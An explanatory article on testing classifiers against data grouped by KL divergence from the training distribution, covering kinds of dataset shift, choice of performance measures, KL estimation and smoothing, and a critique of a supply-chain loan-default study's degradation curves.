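# Testing a classifier on data grouped by KL divergence from its training distribution

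## What the method measures and how it is carried out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a borrower "will default" or "will repay", or a tissue image "tumour" or "normal". Developers fit it to training data, which are examples whose classes they already know, and it usually makes more mistakes on data unlike those examples. To study this drop in performance, a tester can take labelled data from a different population and divide them into groups. The tester then measures how much each group differs from the training data, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and scores the classifier on each group. A plot of the scores against the divergence is called a degradation curve.

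Many evaluations report one score for all the new data. This score averages over data close to the training set and data far from it, so it cannot show how performance changes between the two. According to *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), a common concern in robustness research is that a strong average can hide fragile behaviour on minority groups or after a distribution shift.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a frozen tumour classifier on tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each used a different type. Both outside hospitals were far from the reference on all four of the study's measures of shift, which did not include KL divergence. At one, the classifier's ability to rank tumour images above normal ones fell by about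 0.25, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the other, it rose by 0.03 to 0.05. Averaging the two gives a loss of roughly 0.1, which describes neither hospital. The hospital without a loss was about twice as far from the reference as the other on one of the measures, so a large distance does not guarantee a large loss.

### Source data, target data and kinds of shift

Developers train the classifier on the source data, a term that also covers the distribution those data come from. The target data are labelled data from a different population, used to test the classifier. Each example has an input, described by a set of features, and a label, which is the input's true class. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used several names for the same kind of change between source and target data,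 and also used a single name for different kinds.

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes but each class looks the same, as when a disease is more common in one hospital than in another but has the same symptoms in both. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, a borrower with a given record of late payments becomes less likely to default because banks now allow more time to pay. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) suspect that such relief measures explain a change they measured in Brazilian credit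 data from early 2020.

Covariate shift can lower a classifier's performance even though the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The classifier may have had few training examples of the inputs that are now common, or the inputs may move to where the classes are hard to tell apart. In one of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' examples, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in the source and around −1 and 1 in the target. The boundary between the classes is at 0, where both are equally likely, so even the best possible classifier makes more errors on the target.

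The three kinds of shift also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients at the source hospital and 30% at a second one, and that at both hospitals a certain symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. This is pure label shift. Yet the share of patients with the symptom rises from 17% to 31%, so the inputs have also shifted, and the chance that a patient with the symptom is ill rises from 47% to 77%. A tester who computed a divergence from the symptom alone would detect the change but could not tell which kind of shift it was. When Polo and colleagues changed only the class frequencies in image and text data, their tests also detected a shift in the features and in the relation of label to features.

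### Recall, precision, F1 and AUROC

Four performance measures are common in studies of this type. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, such as the share of loan defaulters it identifies. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

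The choice among them matters because some change with the frequency of the classes even when the classifier treats each class exactly as before. Take a classifier that flags every patient with the symptom at the two hospitals above:

| Measure | Source hospital (10% ill) | Second hospital (30% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

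F1 is 0.20 higher at the second hospital only because more patients there are ill. If the distant groups in a ranking contained fewer positives, F1 would fall along the curve for the same reason. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists accuracy, precision and F1 among the measures that depend on class frequency. AUROC is largely unaffected by it. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found AUROC mostly flat as class frequency changed, apart from minor fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score falls below the threshold for flagging a case while the order stays the same, recall drops to zero and AUROC does not change.

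Precision, recall and F1 can change differently on the same data. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates nine steps of increasing drift. At the sixth, precision has fallen from 0.783 to 0.683 and F1 from 0.807 to 0.752, while recall is 0.836, slightly above its starting value of 0.833. A plot of recall alone would show no loss at that step. The consequences of each kind of error are a sensible guide to which measure to use. *TransCORALNet* (Shi, Siebes and Mehrkanoon, 2023), a study of loan defaults, used recall because a missed defaulter costs a bank more than a false alarm, and added F1 because wrongly labelling a sound borrower can lose the bank a customer.

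### KL divergence and its two directions

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, weighted by their probabilities under P. The ratio P(x)/Q(x), called the density ratio, is how much more probable x is under P than under Q. For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, positive otherwise, and has no upper limit.

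Consider a single feature with two categories, such as whether a loan has a guarantor. In the source, 80% of loans have one and 20% do not. For a group of target loans that splits 70/30,

KL(group‖source) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028 nats

and for a group that splits 40/60,

KL(group‖source) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.382 nats

The second group's share of guaranteed loans has moved four times as far as the first group's, but its divergence is almost fourteen times as large, because KL behaves like a squared distance for small shifts. If performance falls by the same amount with each percentage point of change in the data, a degradation curve plotted against KL therefore drops steeply near the source and flattens further out.

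Swapping P and Q gives a different number. The table adds a third group, in which every loan has a guarantor.

| Group | KL(group‖source) | KL(source‖group) |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 100/0 | 0.223 | infinite |
| 40/60 | 0.382 | 0.335 |

KL(group‖source) uses the group's probabilities as weights, so it is large when data that are common in the group are rare in the source, and infinite when the group contains something the source lacks. Data found only in the source add nothing directly, so the 100/0 group's 0.223 nats come entirely from its surplus of guaranteed loans. KL(source‖group) uses the source's probabilities as weights instead. It is infinite for the 100/0 group because loans without a guarantor exist in the source but have probability zero in the group. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) gives the general rule that the divergence grows without bound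 wherever the second distribution approaches zero and the first does not.

The direction of the KL divergence can therefore change how the groups rank. The 100/0 group's divergence is between those of the other two groups in one column and larger than both in the other. Yet guaranteed loans are the majority in that group, as in the source, and the minority in the 40/60 group. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (2022) objects that KL, because it takes the logarithm of small probabilities, can rate a shift as more severe than one that reverses which class is most common.

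For testing a classifier, KL(group‖source) is usually the better choice. Polo and colleagues use it because it gives most weight to the regions where most target data lie, and the classifier will have to handle inputs from those regions. It is infinite when a group contains inputs that have zero probability in training. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) points out that the training data do not define how such inputs relate to labels, so predictions on them have no guarantee without further assumptions. The reverse direction, KL(source‖group), is infinite whenever a group omits a category found in the training data, and a group of a dozen loans will omit many. Testers who do not want to favour either distribution can use a symmetrised KL, such as the sum of the two directions, but that sum is infinite if either direction is.

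KL divergence compares two distributions, so it isn't suited to measuring single examples. If 80% of training loans have a guarantor, a single loan treated as its own group would have a divergence of 0.223 nats with a guarantor and 1.609 without one, whatever population it came from. The number would only show how common such loans are in the training data. With continuous features, it would be infinite for every example. Studies that sort single examples need another measure, such as the distance to the most similar training examples.

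### The procedure

A test of this kind has eight steps.

1. Choose the features, or a learned representation of the inputs, in which to compare the data.
2. Choose the groups, preferably units that exist for their own reasons, such as hospitals or supply chains.
3. Estimate each group's KL divergence from the source, in the same direction for all.
4. Rank the groups by their divergence.
5. Combine them into nested groups or disjoint bins, if single groups are too small to score.
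6. Score the classifier on each, without retraining or adjusting it in between.
7. Put an interval around each score.
8. Plot the scores against divergence.

The first step, choosing between raw inputs and a learned representation, can change how the groups rank. A learned representation is the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an image or a text. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) allows both raw inputs and representations in its theory of shift. Adding a feature never lowers the true KL divergence, and raises it if the feature differs between source and group, whether or not the classifier uses that feature. For example, adding a column for the make of scanner could move a hospital to the high-divergence end of the curve without changing the predictions.

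For a few categories, the tester can count frequencies and apply the formula. With many features, counting fails because most combinations occur once or never. Polo and colleagues instead train a second classifier to distinguish source examples from group examples. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an example a 75% probability of coming from the group, the odds are 3 to 1, so the estimated density ratio is 3. This matches the true ratio for a loan without a guarantor in the 40/60 group, which is 0.6/0.2. When the numbers are unequal, the tester corrects the odds for the difference. The tester then averages the logarithm of the ratio over group examples held back from training to estimate KL(group‖source). The error of this estimate depends on the size of the group and the strength of the second classifier.

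The estimated divergence is rarely exactly zero, even for a group drawn from the source distribution, so the estimates need a baseline. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches from their reference hospitals, measured each against the whole reference set, and divided every later shift score by the average. Polo and colleagues use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the "source" and "target" tags many times and count how often the shuffled data give a divergence at least as large as the original data did.

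If the comparison uses features alone, labels aren't needed until the sixth step, when the classifier is scored. A tester could rank a hundred hospitals first and then pay for labels at only a handful of them, spread along the ranking. The drawback is that two groups with the same inputs get the same divergence even if concept shift has changed the correct answers in one of them. Capturing that difference requires a divergence computed over features and labels together.

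Shi and colleagues measured how far each of 80 supply chains diverged from the whole source and sorted the chains by that divergence. They then tested their models on nested groups, each contained in the one before: all 80 chains, then the 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10 most distant. Nested groups are larger than separate slices would be, but neighbouring groups share much of their data, which shrinks the differences in accuracy between them. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of the loans in the ten most distant chains and 90% of those in the next ten, and both sets have the same number of loans. Its accuracy is then 80% on the nested group of 20 and 70% on the group of 10, a difference of 10 percentage points instead of the 20 between the separate sets.

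Shi and colleagues set a combined group's horizontal position to the average of its chains' divergences, which can differ greatly from the divergence of the combined data. In the guarantor example, a 60/40 group and a 100/0 group have divergences of 0.105 and 0.223 nats from the source, an average of 0.164. When the two groups are combined in equal numbers, the data split 80/20 like the source, so the divergence is zero.

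Disjoint bins share no examples, so each point on the curve comes from separate data, but the samples are smaller. *CaliPPer* (2026), which evaluates models that predict molecular binding, sorts individual examples by distance and divides them into four to eight bins of equal size. To set the number of bins, it divides the number of examples in the rarer class by eight and rounds down, staying within those limits, so 40 examples in the rarer class give five bins. It then summarizes the curve with the correlation between distance and score, which shows how consistently performance falls, and the slope of a fitted line, which shows how fast. With so few points, only a strong correlation is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, it must be below −0.95 with four bins or below −0.71 with eight.

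Intervals usually come from resampling, which means redrawing the examples in a group with replacement, recomputing the score, repeating this many times, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Performance metrics in machine learning* lists the unit of resampling among the choices that determine an interval's width. Loans in one supply chain tend to do well or badly together, so redrawing single loans makes the interval too narrow, and redrawing whole chains is safer. The same caution applies to the hospital study, where Guan and Zhou scored 20 batches of 5,000 images from a hospital with 34,904 images, so the batches overlap heavily. The close agreement between batches gives a precise estimate of the loss at that hospital, but the 20 batches count as a single point when measuring the relation between distance and loss across hospitals.

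## Loan defaults in 80 supply chains ranked by KL divergence

A bank that starts lending in a new supply chain has no repayment history there, so it has to assess borrowers with a classifier trained on loans from other chains. Shi, Siebes and Mehrkanoon designed a neural network, TransCORALNet, for this situation and compared it with nine other models on 80 unfamiliar chains, using the KL ranking and nested groups described above. They posted the study in November 2023, with public code, and an online bibliography of Mehrkanoon's work lists a 2025 version in *Expert Systems with Applications*.

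### The records and the ranking

The data are loan records from a Chinese commercial bank for 2015 to 2021. No supply chain appears in both the source and the target.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 82,227 | 5,632 |
| Supply chains | 453 | 80 |
| Stated mean records per chain | 182 | 81 |
| Smallest and largest chain | 3 and 15,336 | 11 and 340 |
| Share of records in default | 13% | 11% |

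The stated target mean is 81 records per chain, but 5,632 records in 80 chains average 70.4, so the estimates below use 70.4. The stated source mean matches the other figures.

Each record has 21 features. Sixteen are categories, such as company type, guarantee type and credit rating. The other five are numbers: the length of the borrower's relationship with the bank and four deposit and credit balances.

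Shi and colleagues do not say how they estimated the KL divergence. They describe it as the information lost when target data are used to approximate source data, which is KL(source‖group). In this direction, estimating frequencies by simple counting gives an infinite divergence for any chain that lacks one of the source's categories, as nearly all small chains will. Yet the average divergences they plot rise gradually from group to group, so they must have done something other than simple counting, such as adding a small constant to every frequency.

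A chain's rank may depend on the size of such a constant, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose 2% of source loans have a certain type of guarantee and no loan in a small chain does. If the tester replaces the chain's zero with 0.001, this category adds 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.001) ≈ 0.06 nats to the divergence. With 0.000001, it adds about 0.20 nats. Small chains also tend to get inflated divergences, so some of the ten "most distant" chains may rank there only because they are small.

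The ranking also depends on how many records each supply chain contributes to the source. One chain accounts for 15,336 of the source records, or 19%, so a target chain that resembles it will look close to the source. A target chain that resembles a source chain of 50 loans may look distant, even though the classifier has trained on similar borrowers.

A divergence between whole records also counts changes in features that barely affect the predictions, and it is unclear which features those are. Shi and colleagues examined TransCORALNet's attention scores, the weights the network gives to pairs of features, and concluded that "government platform finance" was one of the three most important features. In *Trans-XFed*, Shi, Siebes and Mehrkanoon (2025) trained a different network on the same bank's data, traced its predictions back to the features with another technique, and found that government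 platform finance had a minimal effect. If a chain ranks as distant mainly because of this feature, its predictions should suffer according to the first analysis but hardly at all according to the second.

### The ten models

Shi and colleagues trained all five models on source records only. Four are conventional: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) and a support vector machine. The fifth is a plain neural network.

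The other five use domain adaptation, which trains on labelled source data and on target data without its labels. The aim is to represent both populations similarly, so that a rule learned on one also works on the other. DANN and CADA train a second network to tell source records from target records, while the main network learns representations that make this difficult. MMD and DeepCORAL instead add a penalty for statistical differences between the two sets of representations.

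TransCORALNet combines DeepCORAL's penalty with a transformer, a type of neural network that uses attention to relate features to one another. Its training minimizes

total loss = weighted classification loss + λ × ‖C_s − C_t‖² / (4d²)

C_s and C_t are the covariance matrices of the source and target data, which record how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The number of dimensions is d, and the squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences between matching entries. The weight λ rises from near 0 to 1 during training, so the network first learns mainly to classify, and aligning the two populations counts for more as training goes on. The penalty depends only on covariances, so if every target value were higher than its source counterpart by the same amount, the penalty would be zero even though the KL divergence would be positive.

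All five adaptation models also weight classification errors on defaulters three times as heavily as errors on sound borrowers (0.75 against 0.25), while the plain neural network and the conventional models don't use this weighting.

### Recall falls on new chains and again along the ranking

The table gives recall on defaulters for five of the ten models. The validation column covers source records that Shi and colleagues held back from training. The other columns cover the nested groups, from all 80 target chains to the 10 most distant.

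| Model | Validation | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Plain neural network | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| DANN | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepCORAL | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| TransCORALNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

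TransCORALNet did best from the group of 60 onwards. On all 80 chains, DANN had higher recall than TransCORALNet (0.80 against 0.78), although Shi and colleagues write that TransCORALNet did best in every target group.

Much of the loss in recall occurs between the validation data and the full target, a comparison that doesn't use the ranking. The random forest's recall falls by 0.20 there, and by another 0.14 between the full target and the ten most distant chains. TransCORALNet's recall falls by 0.11 at each step. The plain neural network's recall falls more at the second step, by 0.08 and then 0.24.

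The early loss is probably due in part to how Shi and colleagues split the source data. They divided the records 80/20 and describe no step to keep loans from the same chain together. The training data therefore usually includes other loans from a validation loan's chain, but none from a target loan's chain. The drop in performance from validation to target then includes everything that makes an unseen chain harder to classify, whether or not it affects the divergence. A tester could separate out the effect of unseen chains by holding out whole source chains and using them as the baseline.

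How steeply the models decline relative to each other depends on the measure. Recall falls by 0.14 along the ranking for both the random forest and DeepCORAL, but that is a third of the random forest's recall and less than a fifth of DeepCORAL's. Shi and colleagues use a relative measure, but they divide the drop from the training score by the test score instead of the usual training score. For the random forest on the last ten chains, this gives (0.71 − 0.29)/0.29, or 145%, instead of 59%. For TransCORALNet, it gives 34% instead of 26%. Their formula makes the random forest's decline about four times as large as TransCORALNet's, compared with a little over twice as large under the usual formula.

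### Recovering disjoint bins from the nested groups

A tester can work out recall for separate sets of chains from the nested groups if every chain has the same number of defaulters. The recall on 80 chains is then an average in which the nearest 20 chains have a weight of 20 and the remaining 60 a weight of 60. For the random forest,

recall on the nearest 20 = (80 × 0.43 − 60 × 0.41) / 20 = 0.49

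The same subtraction at each step gives six disjoint bins. The last column shows the largest error that rounding in the published figures could cause.

| Chains, nearest first | Random forest | Plain network | DANN | DeepCORAL | TransCORALNet | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.78 | ±0.035 |
| 21–40 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 | ±0.025 |
| 41–50 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | ±0.035 |
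| 51–60 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 | ±0.025 |
| 61–70 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | ±0.015 |
| 71–80 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | ±0.005 |

TransCORALNet's recall is roughly flat across the first 70 chains and drops only in the last ten. The nested figures (0.77, 0.72, 0.67) look like a gradual decline because the 0.72 averages recall of 0.77 in chains 61 to 70 and 0.67 in the last ten. The random forest's recall is about 0.50 in the nearest 40 chains, a little under 0.40 in the next 30, and 0.29 in the last ten.

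The ranking doesn't sort the middle chains by difficulty. All five models shown here have higher recall on chains 51 to 60 than on chains 41 to 50, and for the plain network the difference is 0.20. But the last ten chains are the hardest for all ten models in the study. This is strong evidence that those chains are hard, but because the models were tested on the same loans, it is only one observation about the link between high divergence and low recall.

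The assumption that defaulters are evenly spread is probably not exactly right, because the target chains range from 11 to 340 records. DANN's recall of 0.98 on the nearest 20 chains is suspect because it is well above the model's 0.82 on the validation data. If those chains held 40% of the defaulters instead of 25%, the figure would be 0.89. TransCORALNet's flat stretch depends less on the assumption. Its recall is 0.78 on both the 80 and the 60 chains, so it must also be 0.78 on the nearest 20, apart from rounding, however many defaulters they contain. Its recall on chains 61 to 70 would be 0.74 if the last ten chains held 30% of the defaulters in their group of 20, and 0.84 if they held 70%.

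F1 can't be separated in the same way because it isn't an average over defaulters. It also depends on how many sound borrowers the model flags, so the calculation would need the number of false alarms in each group.

### How precise the recall figures are

The published scores have no intervals. The recall of a group depends on its number of defaulters, which is far smaller than its number of loans. Ten chains of average size hold about 700 records, and at a default rate of 11% about 77 of these are defaults. For a recall r measured on n defaulters, an approximate 95% interval is

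r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.67 and n = 77, this gives about ±0.10, or roughly 0.57 to 0.77. Using the stated mean of 81 records per chain hardly changes the result, but the actual size of the ten chains matters more. If they averaged only 20 records each, they would contain about 22 defaulters and the interval would be ±0.20.

The formula also treats the defaulters as independent, but those in the same supply chain are not. With about eight defaulters per chain, a correlation of 0.1 in whether the model finds them would make the interval about 30% wider.

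On the last ten chains, TransCORALNet leads its nearest rivals, DANN and DeepCORAL, by 0.05, or about four of the 77 defaulters. This is well inside the interval for either score. A paired comparison could be more precise because the models scored the same loans, so the defaulters that both found or both missed cancel out. But even if TransCORALNet found four defaulters that DeepCORAL missed, and DeepCORAL found none that TransCORALNet missed, two equally good models would produce a split at least this one-sided 12.5% of the time. A lead of 0.05 would need about 120 defaulters to be significant at the usual 5% level, even with every disagreement in TransCORALNet's favour.

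The larger differences are much more reliable. On the same ten chains, TransCORALNet's recall is 0.32 higher than the plain neural network's and 0.38 higher than the random forest's. Even without pairing, the intervals for these gaps are about ±0.15.

If defaulters are again assumed to be spread evenly, the plain network's recall falls from 0.62 on the nearest 70 chains combined to 0.35 on the last ten, a difference of 0.27 with an interval of about ±0.11. TransCORALNet's recall falls from 0.80 to 0.67. This difference of 0.13 only just exceeds its interval of ±0.11, and would not exceed it if the interval were widened to account for loans in the same chain. The study therefore gives good evidence that the plain network does badly on the most distant chains, but it remains unclear whether TransCORALNet's recall really falls there.

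### F1 and the share of defaulters

Shi and colleagues also report F1 for the same groups.

| Model | Validation | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Plain neural network | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| DANN | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| DeepCORAL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
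| TransCORALNet | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On this measure TransCORALNet loses only 0.02 between the validation data and the full target, although its recall falls by 0.11.

As with the two hospitals earlier, F1 can change along the ranking just because the default rate changes. Suppose a model finds 70% of defaulters and wrongly flags 5% of sound borrowers at any default rate. Among 1,000 loans with a default rate of 13%, it flags 91 defaulters and about 44 sound borrowers, for an F1 of 0.69. At a default rate of 5%, it flags 35 defaulters and about 48 sound borrowers, for an F1 of 0.53. This drop of 0.16 is more than twice TransCORALNet's drop of 0.07 along the ranking.

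The overall default rate is 13% in the source and 11% in the target, a difference that would lower the F1 of this hypothetical model by only about 0.02. But Shi and colleagues don't give the default rate of each nested group, and rates can vary more between small sets of chains. Even in *Trans-XFed*, where they divided the bank's data into four sets of more than 13,000 loans each, the rates ranged from 11.75% to 14.04%.

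The published figures give some indirect evidence. Precision follows from recall R and F1:

precision = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

| Model | Validation | All 80 chains | Last 10 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Plain neural network | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| DANN | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| DeepCORAL | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| TransCORALNet | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Rounding could move most of these values by up to 0.03, and the random forest's last value could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.84. If defaults were much rarer in the last ten chains, precision would fall for every model that kept flagging the same share of sound borrowers. But precision halves for the plain network, falls only slightly for TransCORALNet and holds steady for the random forest, so a lower default rate alone can't explain the pattern. The plain network seems to have become worse at distinguishing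 defaulters from sound borrowers. The random forest flags fewer defaulters, but about the same share of the borrowers it flags still default.

The same arithmetic explains why TransCORALNet's F1 barely changes between the validation data and the target. If the validation data have the source's default rate of 13%, the model wrongly flags about 9% of sound borrowers there and about 6% in the target. It also catches a smaller share of defaulters in the target, but the drop in false alarms offsets most of the effect on F1. A bank that loses more from a missed defaulter than from a false alarm would still be worse off.

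### Target data in training

Unlike the other five models, the adaptation models were trained using target data. Shi and colleagues used a program called CTGAN to learn the patterns in the 5,632 real target records and generate about 66,000 synthetic ones, matching the number of source training records. The adaptation penalty uses the features of the synthetic records but not their labels. The 5,632 real records are also the test data, so training indirectly used the features of the loans on which the adaptation models were tested.

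This use of the data is legitimate because loan applications from a new chain arrive well before anyone knows who will default. A bank could collect the applications' features and adapt its model in the meantime. But it needs enough applications first, and the results don't show how the adapted models would do on an 81st chain that contributed no data to training.

Access to target data also changes what the horizontal axis means. For the random forest, KL divergence measures how far a chain is from all the training data. For TransCORALNet, it measures the distance from only the labelled part of that data, because the synthetic records resemble the target. TransCORALNet's flatter curve is evidence that training with target data can reduce the loss on distant chains, but not that the network would perform better under a shift absent from its training data.

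The weighted loss is a separate advantage, and it affects recall even without any shift. On the validation data, DeepCORAL has higher recall than the plain network (0.88 against 0.67) but lower precision (0.61 against 0.73). Much of this gap comes from accepting more false alarms to catch more defaulters. The choice of loss function can matter a lot on these loans. In later experiments in *Trans-XFed*, Shi and colleagues trained the same network with a different loss function but the same class weights, and recall on data from the same lenders fell from 0.89 to 0.61 while precision rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

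The study doesn't include a plain network with a weighted loss or a random forest with a lower threshold for flagging a borrower. Its results therefore can't show how much of TransCORALNet's 0.32 lead over the plain network on the last ten chains comes from adaptation and how much from flagging borrowers more readily. The recall curves would be easier to compare if each model's threshold were set to flag the same share of sound borrowers in the validation data. Reporting AUROC would also help because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

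DeepCORAL and TransCORALNet make the fairest comparison in the study because both use the synthetic target data, the weighted loss and the covariance penalty, and they differ mainly in the transformer. The gap between them on the last ten chains is the lead of 0.05, or about four defaulters.

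## How the size of a group changes its measured divergence

Suppose a tester draws groups of loans at random from the source data and estimates each group's divergence from the source. The true divergences are all zero because every group comes from the same distribution. But the usual estimates are positive, and they are largest for the smallest groups. When groups differ in size, as the 80 supply chains do, their ranking by estimated KL divergence can partly reflect their sizes.

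### Groups drawn from the source itself

Suppose the features sort loans into 50 equally common cells, where a cell is one combination of feature values. A group of 11 loans can occupy at most 11 cells. The estimate of KL(group‖source) is lowest when each loan falls in a different cell. Each occupied cell then holds 1/11 of the group and 1/50 of the source, so the estimate is at least ln(50/11) ≈ 1.51 nats.

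A short derivation gives the average for larger groups. Let q be a cell's share of the source and p̂ its share of a group of n loans. When the two are close,

KL(group‖source) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ − q)² / q

In a random sample, the average of (p̂ − q)² is q(1 − q)/n. Substituting this leaves ½ Σ (1 − q)/n. The shares q add up to 1, so with K cells the average estimate is about

(K − 1) / (2n)

Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, reaches the same value from a classical theorem. As n grows, 2n times the estimate approaches a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is K − 1.

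| Loans in the group | (K − 1)/(2n), 50 cells | Exact average, equally common cells |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.23 | 1.65 |
| 70 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 340 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The formula needs several loans per cell, so it gives only a rough estimate in the first row. Agrawal also quotes an upper limit on the average that holds at any sample size, ln(1 + (K − 1)/n), which is 1.70 nats for 11 loans. These values are large for groups with no shift. In the earlier guarantor example, cutting the share of guaranteed loans from 80% to 40% produced a true divergence of 0.38 nats, slightly less than the average estimate for an unshifted group of 70 loans.

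The same excess appears when a group has shifted. If the source shares are known almost exactly, the average excess equals the average divergence of the group's sample from the distribution it was drawn from. This average depends on the group's distribution and size, but not on how far the group is from the source. A group of 340 loans with a true divergence of 0.20 nats would therefore get an estimate of about 0.27 and rank as closer to the source than an unshifted group of 70 loans.

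The effect of this error on a degradation curve depends on whether group size is related to difficulty. If small supply chains are also newer to the bank and harder to assess, recall will fall along the ranking even if divergence has no effect on it. If size and difficulty are unrelated, the error mixes easy and hard groups along the ranking and hides part of any real decline.

### Counts and smoothing

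Counting works best with few cells and many examples in each, because the estimate is infinite if a cell has no examples from the second distribution. Zhao and Lai (2020) note in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* that there is always some chance of an empty cell, so plain counting has infinite bias at any sample size.

The usual fix is smoothing. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses a version for KL(group‖source) that adds a constant c to the source's count in every cell. If the source has N loans, N_i of them in cell i, and there are K cells, the cell's share becomes (N_i + c)/(N + Kc). With tens of thousands of source loans, smoothing changes little except in cells where the source has no loans. If one loan in a group of 70 falls in such a cell, and the source has 82,227 loans, that cell adds about 0.10 nats to the divergence with c = 1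 and 0.17 with c = 0.01.

In the other direction, KL(source‖group), the constant is added to the group's counts and can determine the whole result. For example, two groups might be measured against the same 50 equally common cells. The first is a random draw of 11 source loans that happen to fall in 11 different cells, leaving 39 empty. The second has 340 loans and has shifted, with 14 loans in each of ten cells and 5 in each of the other forty.

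| Constant added to each cell | 11 loans, no shift | 340 loans, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.12 | 0.10 |

With a constant of 1, the shifted group is more distant. With 0.5 or less, the order reverses, and with 0.01 the unshifted group looks about twenty times as far away as the shifted one. The correct order in the first row is partly luck, because adding the same amount to every cell pulls a small group towards an even spread, and this source happens to be evenly spread. If the source were concentrated in a few cells, heavy smoothing would push small groups away from it.

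*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) shows that, in this direction, unsmoothed frequencies can't guarantee any finite divergence from the true distribution. A tester who uses KL(source‖group) therefore has to smooth the frequencies, and should report the smoothing constant and check whether a different constant changes the ranking.

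### The Gaussian formula

For numerical features, a tester can treat both populations as Gaussian (normally distributed). The divergence then depends only on their means and covariance matrices. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, give the formula, which for a group g and a source s with d features is

KL(g‖s) = ½ [ tr(C_s⁻¹C_g) + (m_s − m_g)ᵀ C_s⁻¹ (m_s − m_g) − d + ln(|C_s| / |C_g|) ]

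Here m is a mean, C is a covariance matrix, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the bars denote a determinant. The tester computes the means and covariances from the data and substitutes them into the formula. If one feature's mean moves by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.5 nats.

This estimate also has an upward bias in small groups. A Gaussian in d dimensions has d means and d(d + 1)/2 separate variances and covariances, or d(d + 3)/2 fitted numbers in all. Each adds about 1/(2n) to the average estimate, just as each free cell does in a count, so the bias is roughly

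d(d + 3) / (4n)

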